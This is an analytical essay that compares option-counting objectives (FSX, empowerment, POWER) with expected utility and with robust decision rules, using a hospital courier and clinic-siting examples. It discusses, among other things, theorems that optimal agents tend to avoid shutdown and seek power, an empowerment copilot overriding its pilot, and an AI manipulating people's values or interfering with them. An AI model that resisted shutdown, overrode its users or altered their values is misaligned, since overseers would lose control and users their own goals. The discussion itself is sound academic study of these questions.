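Counting the rooms the courier can reach assumes that each is equally likely to be the goal. If they are not, the courier should add up their probabilities instead. It can reach the lobby from either side, so the bay is better only if an order for it is more likely than orders for the hall, the two wards and the pharmacy combined. Counting therefore still gives the right choice here when the probabilities are fairly unequal, but not when 80% of orders are for the bay, as in the hospital's records.

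If all errands are equally likely, the bay becomes the better exit once an order for it is worth more than 4. A designer who uses the count assumes that payoffs are close enough to equal that no single errand is worth that much.

The hall's expected utility is 0.5 higher than the bay's, so an expected-utility maximiser would not enter the hall if doing so reduced utility by more than 0.5, perhaps because the robot would wake patients on the way. A rule that only counts options can't take this loss into account, because a loss of utility can't be subtracted from a number of options.

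In this derivation, options are valuable only because the agent learns which one it needs while it can still act. If the order never arrives, the courier has to guess where to go, and its chance of being right is one in six whichever exit it takes.

The first premise also explains the problem with the ten tiles in the corner of the grid. If every state is equally probable, a cell that is divided into more states gets a larger share of the probability. Dividing the corner cell into ten states raises the number of goals from 100 to 109 and the corner's share from 1% to about 9%. A designer who does this acts as if orders for the corner had become much more common, although the orders have not changed.

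That list may also be incomplete. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that standard decision theory starts from a list of possible states of the world and does not consider "unknown unknowns" missing from it. The derivation has the same limitation, because it assigns zero probability to any goal the designer did not think of. It therefore supports FSX where the possible goals are known but their probabilities are not, and supports it much less where nobody can complete the list.

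### From ten options to a hundred

Few tasks are all or nothing. If the courier needs somewhere to wait, for instance, most rooms will do to some degree. Suppose there are $K$ end states, each with a payoff drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent learns the payoffs before its final choice and picks the end state with the highest one.

The chance that all $K$ payoffs are below some number $x$ is $x^K$. The average value of the best payoff is therefore

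$$\int_0^1 (1-x^K)\,dx=\frac{K}{K+1}$$

| Options | Average value of the best | Gain from one more option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

Going from ten options to a hundred raises the average payoff by 0.08, so an expected-utility maximiser would refuse to give up 0.1 for the extra ninety. An agent that maximises the number of options would accept the trade, because its rule ignores the 0.1 it gives up.

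Taking the logarithm of the count, as empowerment does in a deterministic world, does not solve the problem. Going from one option to ten adds 3.32 bits, as does going from ten to a hundred, but the first increase raises the average payoff by 0.41 and the second by only 0.08.

Counting options also understates the importance of their quality. A single option with a known payoff of 0.95 is better on average than the best of ten unknown ones, and it takes twenty to beat it. If the unknown payoffs always rise and fall together, extra options add no value, because the best of a hundred is no better than a single one.

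Giving up 0.1 of value for the extra options sometimes makes sense. Suppose each option has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is worth nothing otherwise, as when the courier is looking for one missing key. The best of ten options is then worth 0.10 on average and the best of a hundred is worth 0.63, so the extra ninety add far more than 0.1. When successes are rare and all failures are equally bad, value rises almost in proportion to the number of options, as long as that number is small. Counting options works least well for a robot that already has several acceptable choices.

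### Preferring a coin toss to either result

Expected-utility maximisers obey the *independence axiom*. Roughly, if an agent ranks two prospects equally, swapping one for the other inside a larger gamble should not change how it ranks the gamble. An agent that ranks the east wing and the west wing equally should therefore rank a coin toss between them the same as either wing, because replacing "east" with "west" in the toss gives the west wing whichever way the coin lands.

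Suppose each wing has three rooms, and the courier will not be able to leave the wing it enters.

| Plan | Entropy of where it is sent | Rooms it might reach | Expected option count |
|---|---|---|---|
| East wing for certain | 0 bits | 3 | 3 |
| West wing for certain | 0 bits | 3 | 3 |
| Coin toss | 1 bit | 6 | 3 |

An agent that maximises the entropy of its outcome ranks the two certain plans equally but prefers the coin toss to both. This preference breaks the axiom, so no assignment of utilities to the two wings can reproduce the agent's choices. The axioms in Savage's theorem include a similar condition.

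A plain count also breaks the axiom if the courier counts every room it might reach, because the toss makes all six rooms possible even though the courier would only ever have a choice of three. If it counts the rooms for each result of the toss and averages the counts, it gets three for every plan and obeys the axiom. The count then acts as a utility attached to each state the courier might land in. A designer can make empowerment obey the axiom in the same way, by calculating it for each possible state and averaging the results.

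An agent that breaks the axiom can lose resources for nothing. If the entropy-maximising courier will pay 0.1 for a coin toss, it will pay for another if offered one, because its destination is certain again once the coin has landed. After ten tosses it has paid 1 and is still bound for one of the same two wings. Some theorists argue that training would eliminate agents that accept these losses and leave only expected-utility maximisers, but *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* questions this argument.

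An expected-utility maximiser can have a reason to act randomly. For example, a security robot that tosses a coin to choose each patrol route is harder to avoid than one with a fixed route, because an intruder cannot predict where it will go. Under the maximum occupancy principle, the randomness of an agent's actions counts towards its objective even if nobody is trying to predict them.

### Options that nobody uses

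When the pharmacy order arrives, an FSX courier in the hall does not move. Five rooms are within one step of the hall but only two are within one step of the pharmacy, so entering the pharmacy would lower its count. The derivation from goal ignorance does not justify staying in the hall, because it counts reachable goals on the assumption that the agent will go on to reach the right one. An agent that repeats the count at every step never goes on to reach it, because its horizon also moves forward at every step.

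The same problem arises when an AI system tries to keep a person's options open. In a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Charlie Steiner objects that a system that only wanted him to be powerful would oppose his using that power, because he might use it up. He expects that it would try to persuade or alter him so that he wanted power for its own sake. He compares this change in values to rivers running downhill into the same ocean, since people with very different goals would all end up wanting the same thing and lose the goals they started with.

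Jacob Cannell, who wrote the essay, replies that the path to greatest empowerment is also the best long-term path for any reasonable set of final values. He attributes any difference between the two to short planning horizons or high discount rates, which make an agent care less about later results. For short-term wants, he would add a model of what people value, learned from people. He says this gap is why his title includes the word "almost".

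Cannell's reply is plausible for the early part of a plan. Someone who wants to build a hospital and someone who wants to sail around the world may both begin by saving money. But Cannell also expects the plans of agents with different objectives to diverge after a similar start, and Steiner's objection concerns the part after they diverge.

Extreme patience can make the problem worse. If Ann's savings grow by 5% a year and she discounts the future by 2% a year, each year of waiting raises the present value of what she could buy by about 3%. Waiting another year is always better than spending now, yet if she always waits she buys nothing. If she had to spend the money within thirty years, an expected-utility maximiser acting for her would wait until the last year and then spend it all. A system that maximised her options over the next thirty years would still be saving at the deadline, because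 its horizon would by then extend another thirty years.

Other commenters describe people who deliberately give up options, such as a tourist who takes a submarine trip or an environmentalist who has herself tied to a tree. Cannell answers that many choices that seem to give up power convert it into another kind. The submarine trip gives the tourist a story to tell, which improves her social position. He concedes that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is an exception. His explanation of the trip also seems to get the motive wrong, because many people would still go if they could never tell anyone about it.

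*Assistance via Empowerment* tested a copilot program that helped a person land a simulated spacecraft. When the designers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Cannell attributes this to the game's short horizon, arguing that a hovering craft with limited fuel would eventually crash, so a copilot that looked far enough ahead would land to survive. A longer horizon helps when landing leads to more options later, but it does not help a pilot who wants to land for some other reason.

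A designer can avoid endless hovering by combining the count of reachable states with a task. Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for its current task and for the future tasks it could still complete. They weight the future tasks as heavily as possible while still allowing the agent to finish the current one. A courier built this way would enter the pharmacy when it had an order and avoid needless damage on the way.

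Krakovna and colleagues also found that their method can give an agent a reason to interfere with what people do, which they call an *interference incentive*. Once a patient eats a meal, no future state can include it, so an agent that values future tasks has a reason to take the food away. To remove this incentive, they compare the agent's position with where it would be under a default policy, such as doing nothing. If the agent could reach a goal in $n$ steps, and could have reached it in $n'$ steps under the default policy, its reward for that goal is the smaller of $\gamma^n$ and $\gamma^{n'}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent therefore gets no reward for saving a meal that the patient would have eaten anyway.

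Capping the agent's score on future tasks at what it would get by following the default provably removes the interference incentive in deterministic worlds. In grid tests, the revised agent avoided both interference and side effects. But the cap gives it no reason to create new options, only to preserve existing ones, so the revised rule is considerably more cautious than future state maximisation (FSX).

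### POWER and the theorem about most reward functions

Expected-utility maximisers may keep options open even if they place no value on options themselves. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study when this happens. They define the POWER of a state as the average reward an agent could obtain from there if somebody drew its reward function at random:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

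Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from the distribution $\mathcal D$, and $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that the best policy for $R$ would collect from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control the reward for the state it is already in. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state that gives it a permanent choice of two places to stay has a POWER of 2/3. Both values equal $K/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the number of places where the agent can choose to stay. If the agent can stay in one of two places but can visit the other only every second step, the value is about 0.58 when $\gamma$ is close to 1. POWER therefore depends on both whether the agent has an option and how freely it can use it.

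Turner and colleagues also give a case in which POWER and empowerment differ. Suppose the courier passes through one of two corridors and then ends up in one of two rooms. In the first building the corridor determines the room, while in the second the courier can choose the corridor and the room separately. At each step it has two possible positions in either building, so its empowerment and option count are the same in both. But if one corridor and one room carry rewards, the courier can always collect both in the second building but not always in the first, so POWER is higher in the second.

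Their main theorem concerns "most" reward functions, where "most" is defined by counting the ways to rearrange any given reward function's rewards among the states. If the futures open from one state include a copy of those open from another, at least as many rearrangements give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. Under further conditions, at least as many rearrangements make it optimal to move to the larger set of futures as to the smaller one.

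For example, suppose the courier must turn left to a single room or right to a pair of rooms, and will stay for ever in the room it chooses. The rooms have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Turning right is best in four of the six possible orders, where the 3 is on the right. Whenever turning left is best, swapping the left-hand reward with either reward on the right makes turning right best, so turning left cannot be best in more than half of the orders.

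Being shut down is like the single room, since a switched-off agent cannot go anywhere else. If the courier can either be switched off or stay in any of five rooms, and all six outcomes have different rewards, shutdown is best in only one sixth of the ways to arrange those rewards. Turner and colleagues conclude that, for agents that maximise average reward over the long run, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others.

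An FSX agent avoids shutdown more consistently than an expected-utility maximiser, because being switched off leaves it with an option count of one regardless of what its designers want. An expected-utility maximiser avoids shutdown only if its reward function favours staying on. For example, an expected-utility courier will switch itself off at night if the hospital rewards it for doing so.

The theorem does not imply that keeping the most options open is always the best policy. In another example, Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and one with a POWER of 2/3. The first gives access to everything the second does and one thing more, but the agent does better by going to the second for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions. This can happen when one route leads directly to two rooms, and the other leads to a third room and, by a detour, to the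 same two. The direct route is better whenever one of those two rooms has the highest reward.

A very patient agent, though, loses little utility by taking the detour and more by missing the best room. The longer route can then have the higher expected utility even though the direct route is better under most reward functions. An argument for FSX should therefore distinguish between what most reward functions favour and what maximises expected utility.

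Both POWER and the option count can also include options the agent does not know how to use. Turner and colleagues point out that some sequence of actions would lead a person to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that she has the power to win. They define another version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best one that exists. Under that version, a room locked with a four-digit code would not add to a courier's POWER until the courier learned the code.

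The main results assume an agent that follows an optimal policy in a finite world whose state it can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Turner later extended the theory to many other decision procedures, provided that changing their settings can redirect them from one goal to another.

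### How much the theorem predicts

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* accepts the theorem but argues that it cannot support the fear that artificial agents will disempower humanity. An agent may find something useful for many goals and still not be willing to get it by any means. The paper gives the example of a person who could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if she were sure to get away with it, because she also cares about other people and the rule of law. The uniform-payoff example adds a simpler reason for restraint, which is that an agent with a hundred acceptable options would gain almost nothing from another hundred.

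The paper also objects that an agent that tends to avoid shutdown need not tend to seek control over people. It cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that superintelligent agents may favour keeping options open. But he argues that disempowering people could close options off, because the agent might then have fewer others to interact with.

Another of its objections replaces the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the futures available elsewhere, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem, entering is optimal for most reward functions. Designers could then make an agent safe just by offering it Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all those states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour,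 and the argument about shutdown is undermined too.

This objection is even more damaging to FSX, because an FSX agent actually counts states. Suppose the charging bay has a screen on which the courier can choose any of a hundred patterns, and each pattern counts as a different state of the courier. The courier goes to the bay and stays there. An expected-utility maximiser that cares only about deliveries ignores the screen.

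The paper's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by considering rearrangements of its values. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would favour staying on. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her would be a robber if the two values were swapped, but their upbringing and moral understanding made the swapped values unlikely. Similarly, training may make some rearrangements of an AI system's values far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

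The objection is strong against using the theorem to predict what a trained system will do, but weaker against using it to choose a rule for a robot whose task hasn't been decided. The robot's designer doesn't know which places will matter, so treating them alike is a reasonable start, though less so once the task becomes clearer.

Assuming complete ignorance about an agent's goals does not always determine which plan gives it more power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* represents this ignorance by a random utility function, where any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it. Power is then a useful goal for most agents, but the paper proves that no such goal, including power, can rank every pair of options.

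Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Plan 1 gives the agent a choice between two of them. Plan 2 gives it a 50% chance of choosing from all ten and a 50% chance of getting one fixed outcome. The table gives the average utility of each plan under three assumptions that all treat the ten outcomes alike, followed by the expected option count.

| How utility varies | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Better plan |
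|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 2 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 2 |
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1 |
| *Expected option count* | 2 | 5.5 | 2 |

When only one outcome is bad, having two options is enough to avoid it, and plan 2 is worse because it risks losing that choice. An agent that maximises its expected number of options picks plan 2 in every case, so it assumes something about its goals that ignorance alone does not justify.

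According to the paper, predictions should be better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If plan 2 guaranteed the agent a choice among all ten outcomes, it would do at least as well as plan 1 in every row.

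## Comparison with robust decision rules

A designer who has no probabilities can use a *robust rule* instead of guessing them or counting options. Robust rules select actions with acceptable results across many possible futures, rather than the best result on average. Statisticians and economists proposed the classic ones around 1950, and planners have since applied them to water supply, flood protection and climate policy. Most of them, like FSX, work without probabilities, but they require information about how good each outcome would be, which FSX does not.

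### Four sites for a clinic

Suppose an agent has to choose one of four sites for a clinic before anyone knows who will use it. The patients may be mostly older people, mostly children or a mixture. After choosing the site, the agent learns which scenario holds and picks the best clinic the site allows. Site A allows only a specialist clinic for older people, with values of (10, 0, 5) in the three scenarios, in that order. Site B allows a choice of two clinics, one with values of (6, 2, 4) and the other with (2, 6, 4). Site C allows only a general clinic, with values of (5, 5, 5). Site D allows a choice of six small clinics, each with values of (3, 3, 3).

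Since the agent chooses the clinic last, site B is worth 6 with older patients, 6 with children and 4 with a mixture. The expected utilities below use probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Bold marks each rule's choice.

| Site | Best payoff (older, children, mixture) | Expected utility | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Option count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0, 5 | **8.5** | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 6, 6, 4 | 5.8 | 4 | **4** | 2 |
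| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | **5** | 5 | 1 |
| D | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 7 | **6** |

Site A has the highest expected utility, at 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. Site B's is 0.8 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8, and the other two sites have the same utility in every scenario.

*Maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed, compares the sites by their worst payoffs. If $v(x,s)$ is the best payoff at site $x$ in scenario $s$, the agent chooses

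$$\max_x \min_s v(x,s)$$

Maximin needs a list of scenarios and a ranking of the payoffs, and it picks C. It would still pick C if site A's payoff with older patients were 1,000, because A's worst payoff would still be 0.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the best and worst payoffs:

$$H(x) = w\max_s v(x,s) + (1-w)\min_s v(x,s)$$

The designer chooses the weight $w$, which ranges from 0 (complete pessimism) to 1 (complete optimism). With $w = 0.5$, sites A, B and C all score 5. The rule picks C below that weight and A above it.

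*Minimax regret* comes from Savage, whose theorem also supports expected utility. Regret is the difference between what a site pays in a scenario and what the best site would have paid. The agent chooses the site with the smallest maximum regret:

$$\min_x \max_s \big[\max_y v(y,s) - v(x,s)\big]$$

The best payoffs in the three scenarios are 10, 6 and 5. The regrets are therefore (0, 6, 0) for A, (4, 0, 1) for B, (5, 1, 0) for C and (7, 3, 2) for D, and the rule picks B.

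Regret also depends on which other sites are for sale. If a site E that paid (0, 0, 10) came up for sale, the best payoff with a mixture would rise to 10. B's largest regret would rise to 6, while C's would stay at 5. The agent would switch from B to C because of a site it doesn't buy. Many theorists regard such switches as irrational, but *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) argues that robust choice inherently depends on context and can legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. Option counts avoid the problem, because site E would not change how many clinics any other site allows.

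FSX picks D, which has a lower payoff than B or C in every scenario. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, examine why robust rules disagree and find that this depends largely on whether the ranking of the alternatives changes between scenarios. If one alternative is best in every scenario, the choice of rule doesn't matter. None of the rules above ranks D over C, however pessimistic or optimistic the designer is. Choosing D is therefore not a form of caution; FSX picks it only because the option count leaves out the payoffs.

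### Allowing for error in an estimate

*Info-gap theory*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, its robustness question is how much the data and models can err while the decision still gives an adequate result. The designer supplies the estimate, a way to measure error and a required payoff $r$. For the clinic, the robustness of site $x$ could be

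$$\hat\alpha(x) = \max\Big\{\alpha : \min_{p\,\in\, U(\alpha)} EU_p(x) \ge r\Big\}$$

where $EU_p(x)$ is the site's expected utility under probabilities $p$. The set $U(\alpha)$ contains every set of probabilities that differs from the estimate by moving at most $\alpha$ of probability between scenarios.

Suppose the clinic must pay at least 5 on average. Site A meets this requirement until 0.35 of probability moves from older patients to children, which leaves 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. Site B can tolerate a move of 0.40 towards the mixture. Site C always pays 5, so no error in the probabilities can make it fail, and C is the info-gap choice. If the requirement rises to 6, the choice switches to A, which can tolerate an error of 0.25, while B and C fail even when the estimate is exact. Such a switch occurs where the sites' robustness curves cross. *Info-Gap Economics* (Ben-Haim,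 2016) covers these crossings in a model of monetary policy.

The novelty of this approach is disputed. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), a series of highly critical reviews, classifies the robustness model as a simple instance of maximin. The formula supports this classification, since it gives the largest error whose worst case is still acceptable. In a passage quoted there, Ben-Haim replies that his method can select a policy "without ever specifying how wrong the model actually is". Both points are correct, because the mathematics is a form of maximin but the designer supplies a required payoff instead of a limit on the error.

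McPhail and colleagues object, on more practical grounds, that info-gap is unsuited to deep uncertainty because it measures robustness outwards from one expected future. If the estimate of 80% older patients has no basis, knowing that site A can tolerate an error of 0.35 is not very useful.

### Testing plans against many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues developed *Robust Decision Making* (RDM) at the research organisation RAND. Analysts using RDM run each plan through many simulated futures to find out when it fails, which Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, calls a stress test. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast RDM with using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future.

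Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, illustrate the procedure with a study by Robalino and Lempert of whether governments should subsidise energy-efficient technology as well as tax carbon:

1. The analysts built a simulation in which people's decisions about energy affect the economy, which in turn affects their later decisions.
2. They chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two.
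3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain input. A search program then picked 1,611 combinations of values to represent the full range of possibilities.
4. They varied the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, fixed the others at their averages and calculated each policy's regret in every future.
5. They identified the conditions under which each policy did well. The last step was to search the full range for counterexamples, which could lead to new policies and another round of analysis.

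They found that the combination can do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differ and either the technology brings increasing returns as its use grows or people can learn about it by adopting it.

For the clinic, an analyst could fix the probability of a mixture at 10% and vary the probability of mostly children. Site A has the highest expected utility when the probability of mostly children is below 37%, site B has the highest when it is above 37%, and site D never does. The person in charge then has to judge only whether that probability is more likely to be above or below 37%.

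RDM and FSX both simulate many futures. In most FSX programs, walkers try different actions in one model of the world, so an error in that model would recur in every walker's path. RDM tries the same few plans in many models, so it accounts directly for disagreement about which model is right.

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robustness reintroduces probabilities indirectly. Suppose site C is withdrawn and the analyst compares A and B by the share of scenarios in which they pay at least 5. Each passes in two of the three scenarios. If the analyst splits "mostly children" into "mostly infants" and "mostly teenagers", B passes in three out of four and A in two out of four. The split has the same effect as giving children more probability, just as dividing the corner of the grid into ten tiles did for the option count. Mogensen and Thorstad think the worry may be answerable, and point out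 that RDM's developers present it mainly as a way to find the important trade-offs, which people then have to weigh.

### Counting only acceptable options

One robust rule also counts options. In 1972 the operational researcher Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues proposed it in a study of where to build a series of factories, when the company had to choose the first site long before the last. Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, defines the robustness of a first decision $d$ as

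$$R(d) = \frac{n(S_d)}{n(S)}$$

where $S$ is the set of all options at the planning horizon with acceptable performance, $S_d$ is the part of that set still open after $d$, and $n$ is the number of options in a set. As the Institute for Manufacturing's *Robustness Analysis* explains, the method uses the difference between a decision and a plan to keep flexibility. The company commits itself to the first factory, but can still change its plan for the others.

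The four sites have ten possible clinics between them. Four of them are acceptable if the standard is an average payoff of at least 4 over the three scenarios. The clinics at A and C average 5, both clinics at B average exactly 4, and the six at D average 3. Site B has the highest score because it keeps open two of the four acceptable clinics.

| Average payoff required | A | B | C | D | Choice |
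|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/10 | 2/10 | 1/10 | 6/10 | D |
| 4 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 0 | B |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | A or C |

The first row corresponds to FSX, because all options are acceptable and are therefore counted. A modest threshold removes D's advantage and would also stop a courier from favouring flooded corridors.

A threshold requires less information than expected utility, since the designer only has to sort end states into acceptable and unacceptable. The drawback is that a clinic that averages 4 counts in full while one that averages 3.9 counts for nothing, and one that averages 10 counts no more than one that averages 4. Wong and Rosenhead (2000), in *A rigorous definition of Robustness Analysis*, later revised the score in light of empirical research.

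Taking an average also treats the three scenarios as equally likely. Rosenhead's method can avoid this by giving each decision a separate score for each future. If a clinic must pay at least 4 in the scenario concerned, the scores are:

- older patients: A, B and C each keep open one acceptable clinic out of three
- children: B and C each keep open one out of two
- mixture: B keeps open two out of four, and A and C one each

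Site B scores at least as well as any other site in all three futures, so the agent can choose it without weighing one future against another.

Sometimes the problem sets the threshold, as in McPhail and colleagues' example of a city whose water supply must meet demand. In other cases the threshold depends on the effort of looking for something better. Benham's *Reply to Comment by C. B. Chapman* describes a manager who learns that finding the best solution would be expensive and settles for anything within 5% of it. An FSX designer whose robot has no task yet can't get a threshold in either way, so the threshold is hardest to set where FSX is most attractive.

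*Adaptive pathways* planning applies a similar idea over decades. *A further challenge for adaptation* describes how planners compare strategies by their *tipping points*, the conditions beyond which a strategy no longer works, and by the options that remain after that. Suppose a hospital stands beside a river. An earth bank would protect it until floods rise by 1 metre, and the hospital could then raise the bank or add a floodgate. A concrete wall would work until floods rise by 1.5 metres, but the hospital would then have to move. Planners can compare the two without knowing when floods will reach these levels.

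Like Rosenhead's score, this approach counts only follow-ups that would still meet the objective. Pathways planners also monitor conditions and agree on a signal for starting the next step, set early enough to finish the work before the old defence fails. Waiting has value here, as with the hospital garden, because better information may arrive. Planners stop waiting when the signal comes, but an FSX courier has no such signal, so it stays in the hall after its order has arrived.

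### A floor that shifts without warning

The clinic example puts FSX at a disadvantage because it supplies payoffs. Maximin and minimax regret compare payoffs, so an agent cannot use them when nobody can say what a good outcome would be. It can still count the future states it can reach. The derivation from ignorance about the goal gives this count some justification if the possible goals are known.

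In their 2020 article, Hornischer, Plakolb, Jäger and Füllsack offer a different justification based on survival. If the grid under an agent suddenly shifts by an unknown amount, an agent in the central cell has the best chance of still being on the grid. The central cell, which has the most options, would then also be the most resilient.

Suppose the floor of the 10 by 10 grid shifts by one to four cells in one of the four directions, with all 16 possibilities equally likely. An agent in one of the four central cells survives all 16 shifts, one in the middle of an edge survives 12, and one in a corner survives 8. But if the shift can be anything from one to nine cells, an agent survives exactly 18 of the 36 possibilities from any cell, because moving away from one edge brings it equally closer to the opposite edge. The centre is safer only if small shifts are more likely than large ones,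 and a designer needs some knowledge of the future to know that.

The argument also relies on the agent's distance from the edge, which the option count only sometimes tracks. The largest floor shift that an agent can survive in any direction is four cells at the centre and zero in the corner. This distance is an info-gap measure of robustness, with the floor's present position as the estimate. If the designer divides the corner into ten tiles, an agent that maximises the option count moves to a cell beside the corner, where a two-cell shift can remove the floor from under it.

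Three further premises are needed: shocks have no favoured direction, the map is right, and more reach means better survival. Each can fail.

Suppose the grid is a field beside the sea, and a flood from the west can cover one to nine of its ten columns. An agent in the easternmost column survives every flood, while one in the fifth column from the west drowns if the water covers five or more columns. Planners of coastal defences often face similar uncertainty, because they are unsure how far the sea will rise but do not expect it to fall. Even without probabilities for each possible rise, they can tell from the direction of the threat that the centre is a poor choice.

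The map may also be wrong. If it shows ten columns but the four easternmost were never built, an agent that stands in the sixth column to be near the centre is on the edge. A shift of one cell can destroy it, while an agent in the third column would survive a shift of two cells in either direction.

The 2020 article makes a similar claim, that FSX can help to anticipate the most resilient states under sudden, unpredictable change. Nadin objects that this would require a "daemon", or at least non-algorithmic computation. That requirement is too strong for the shifting floor, because the agent does not need to predict the shift if it knows that shifts are small and equally likely in every direction. His objection is stronger when the shock changes the layout, because a count made on the old map may be a poor guide to the new one.

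A designer who doubts the accuracy of the agent's map can borrow from robust decision rules and count the reachable states on several possible maps. For the courier in the lobby, the hall leads to five states if the wards and pharmacy are open and two if they are locked. The charging bay leads to two either way. The hall leads to at least as many states as the charging bay on both maps, so the courier can choose it without knowing how likely the doors are to be locked. If the hall were better on one map and the charging bay on the other, the designer would need another rule, such as maximin or minimax regret, to compare the counts.

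Being able to reach more places can also make an agent less safe, because routes out of a place are often routes into it. If a fire starts in a ward or the pharmacy, smoke reaches the hall first. The charging bay has one entrance and could have a fire door. A courier that chooses its position by the number of rooms it can reach goes to the hall, although it would be more likely to survive in the bay.

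### Control against disturbances

Rovenskaya and Strelkovskii connect FSX with *robust control*, which also keeps a system safe without predicting exactly what will happen to it. Krasovskii's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* models such problems as a process subject to both control actions and unknown disturbances. The strictest version applies maximin at every step, which means looking for actions that keep the system safe even if the disturbance is always the worst possible.

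If sheer drops replace the walls of the 10 by 10 grid, the agent can fall off. At each step it moves one cell or stays put, then a gust of wind may push it one cell in any of the four directions. From any cell except the four corners, the agent can stay on the grid for ever by stepping inwards whenever it is at an edge. In a corner it can step away from only one of the two drops, and the gust may push it over the other. Robust control therefore treats the other 96 cells as equally safe starting points. Under robust control, an agent with work to do one cell in from the edge can stay there, as long as it steps back whenever a gust pushes it to the edge, whereas an agent under FSX leaves for the middle, where the count is higher.

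If gusts push the agent two cells, no position is safe for ever, because the agent can recover only one cell per step. It is sure to survive three gusts if it starts at the centre, but may not survive even one if it starts in a corner. Here the centre gives the agent more time, as FSX would suggest.

Robust control selects actions based on what an agent can guarantee, and securing a guarantee may require giving up options. In an economic crisis, for example, it could justify a massive early response to prevent one particular disaster, even though the money would then be unavailable for anything else.

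The plain option count includes every state the agent can reach if nothing interferes with it. A designer could bring the two approaches closer by counting only the states the agent can reach regardless of the disturbance. This count would be zero at the faulty cell and five at an ordinary cell in the middle of the grid, so the agent would no longer prefer the faulty one.
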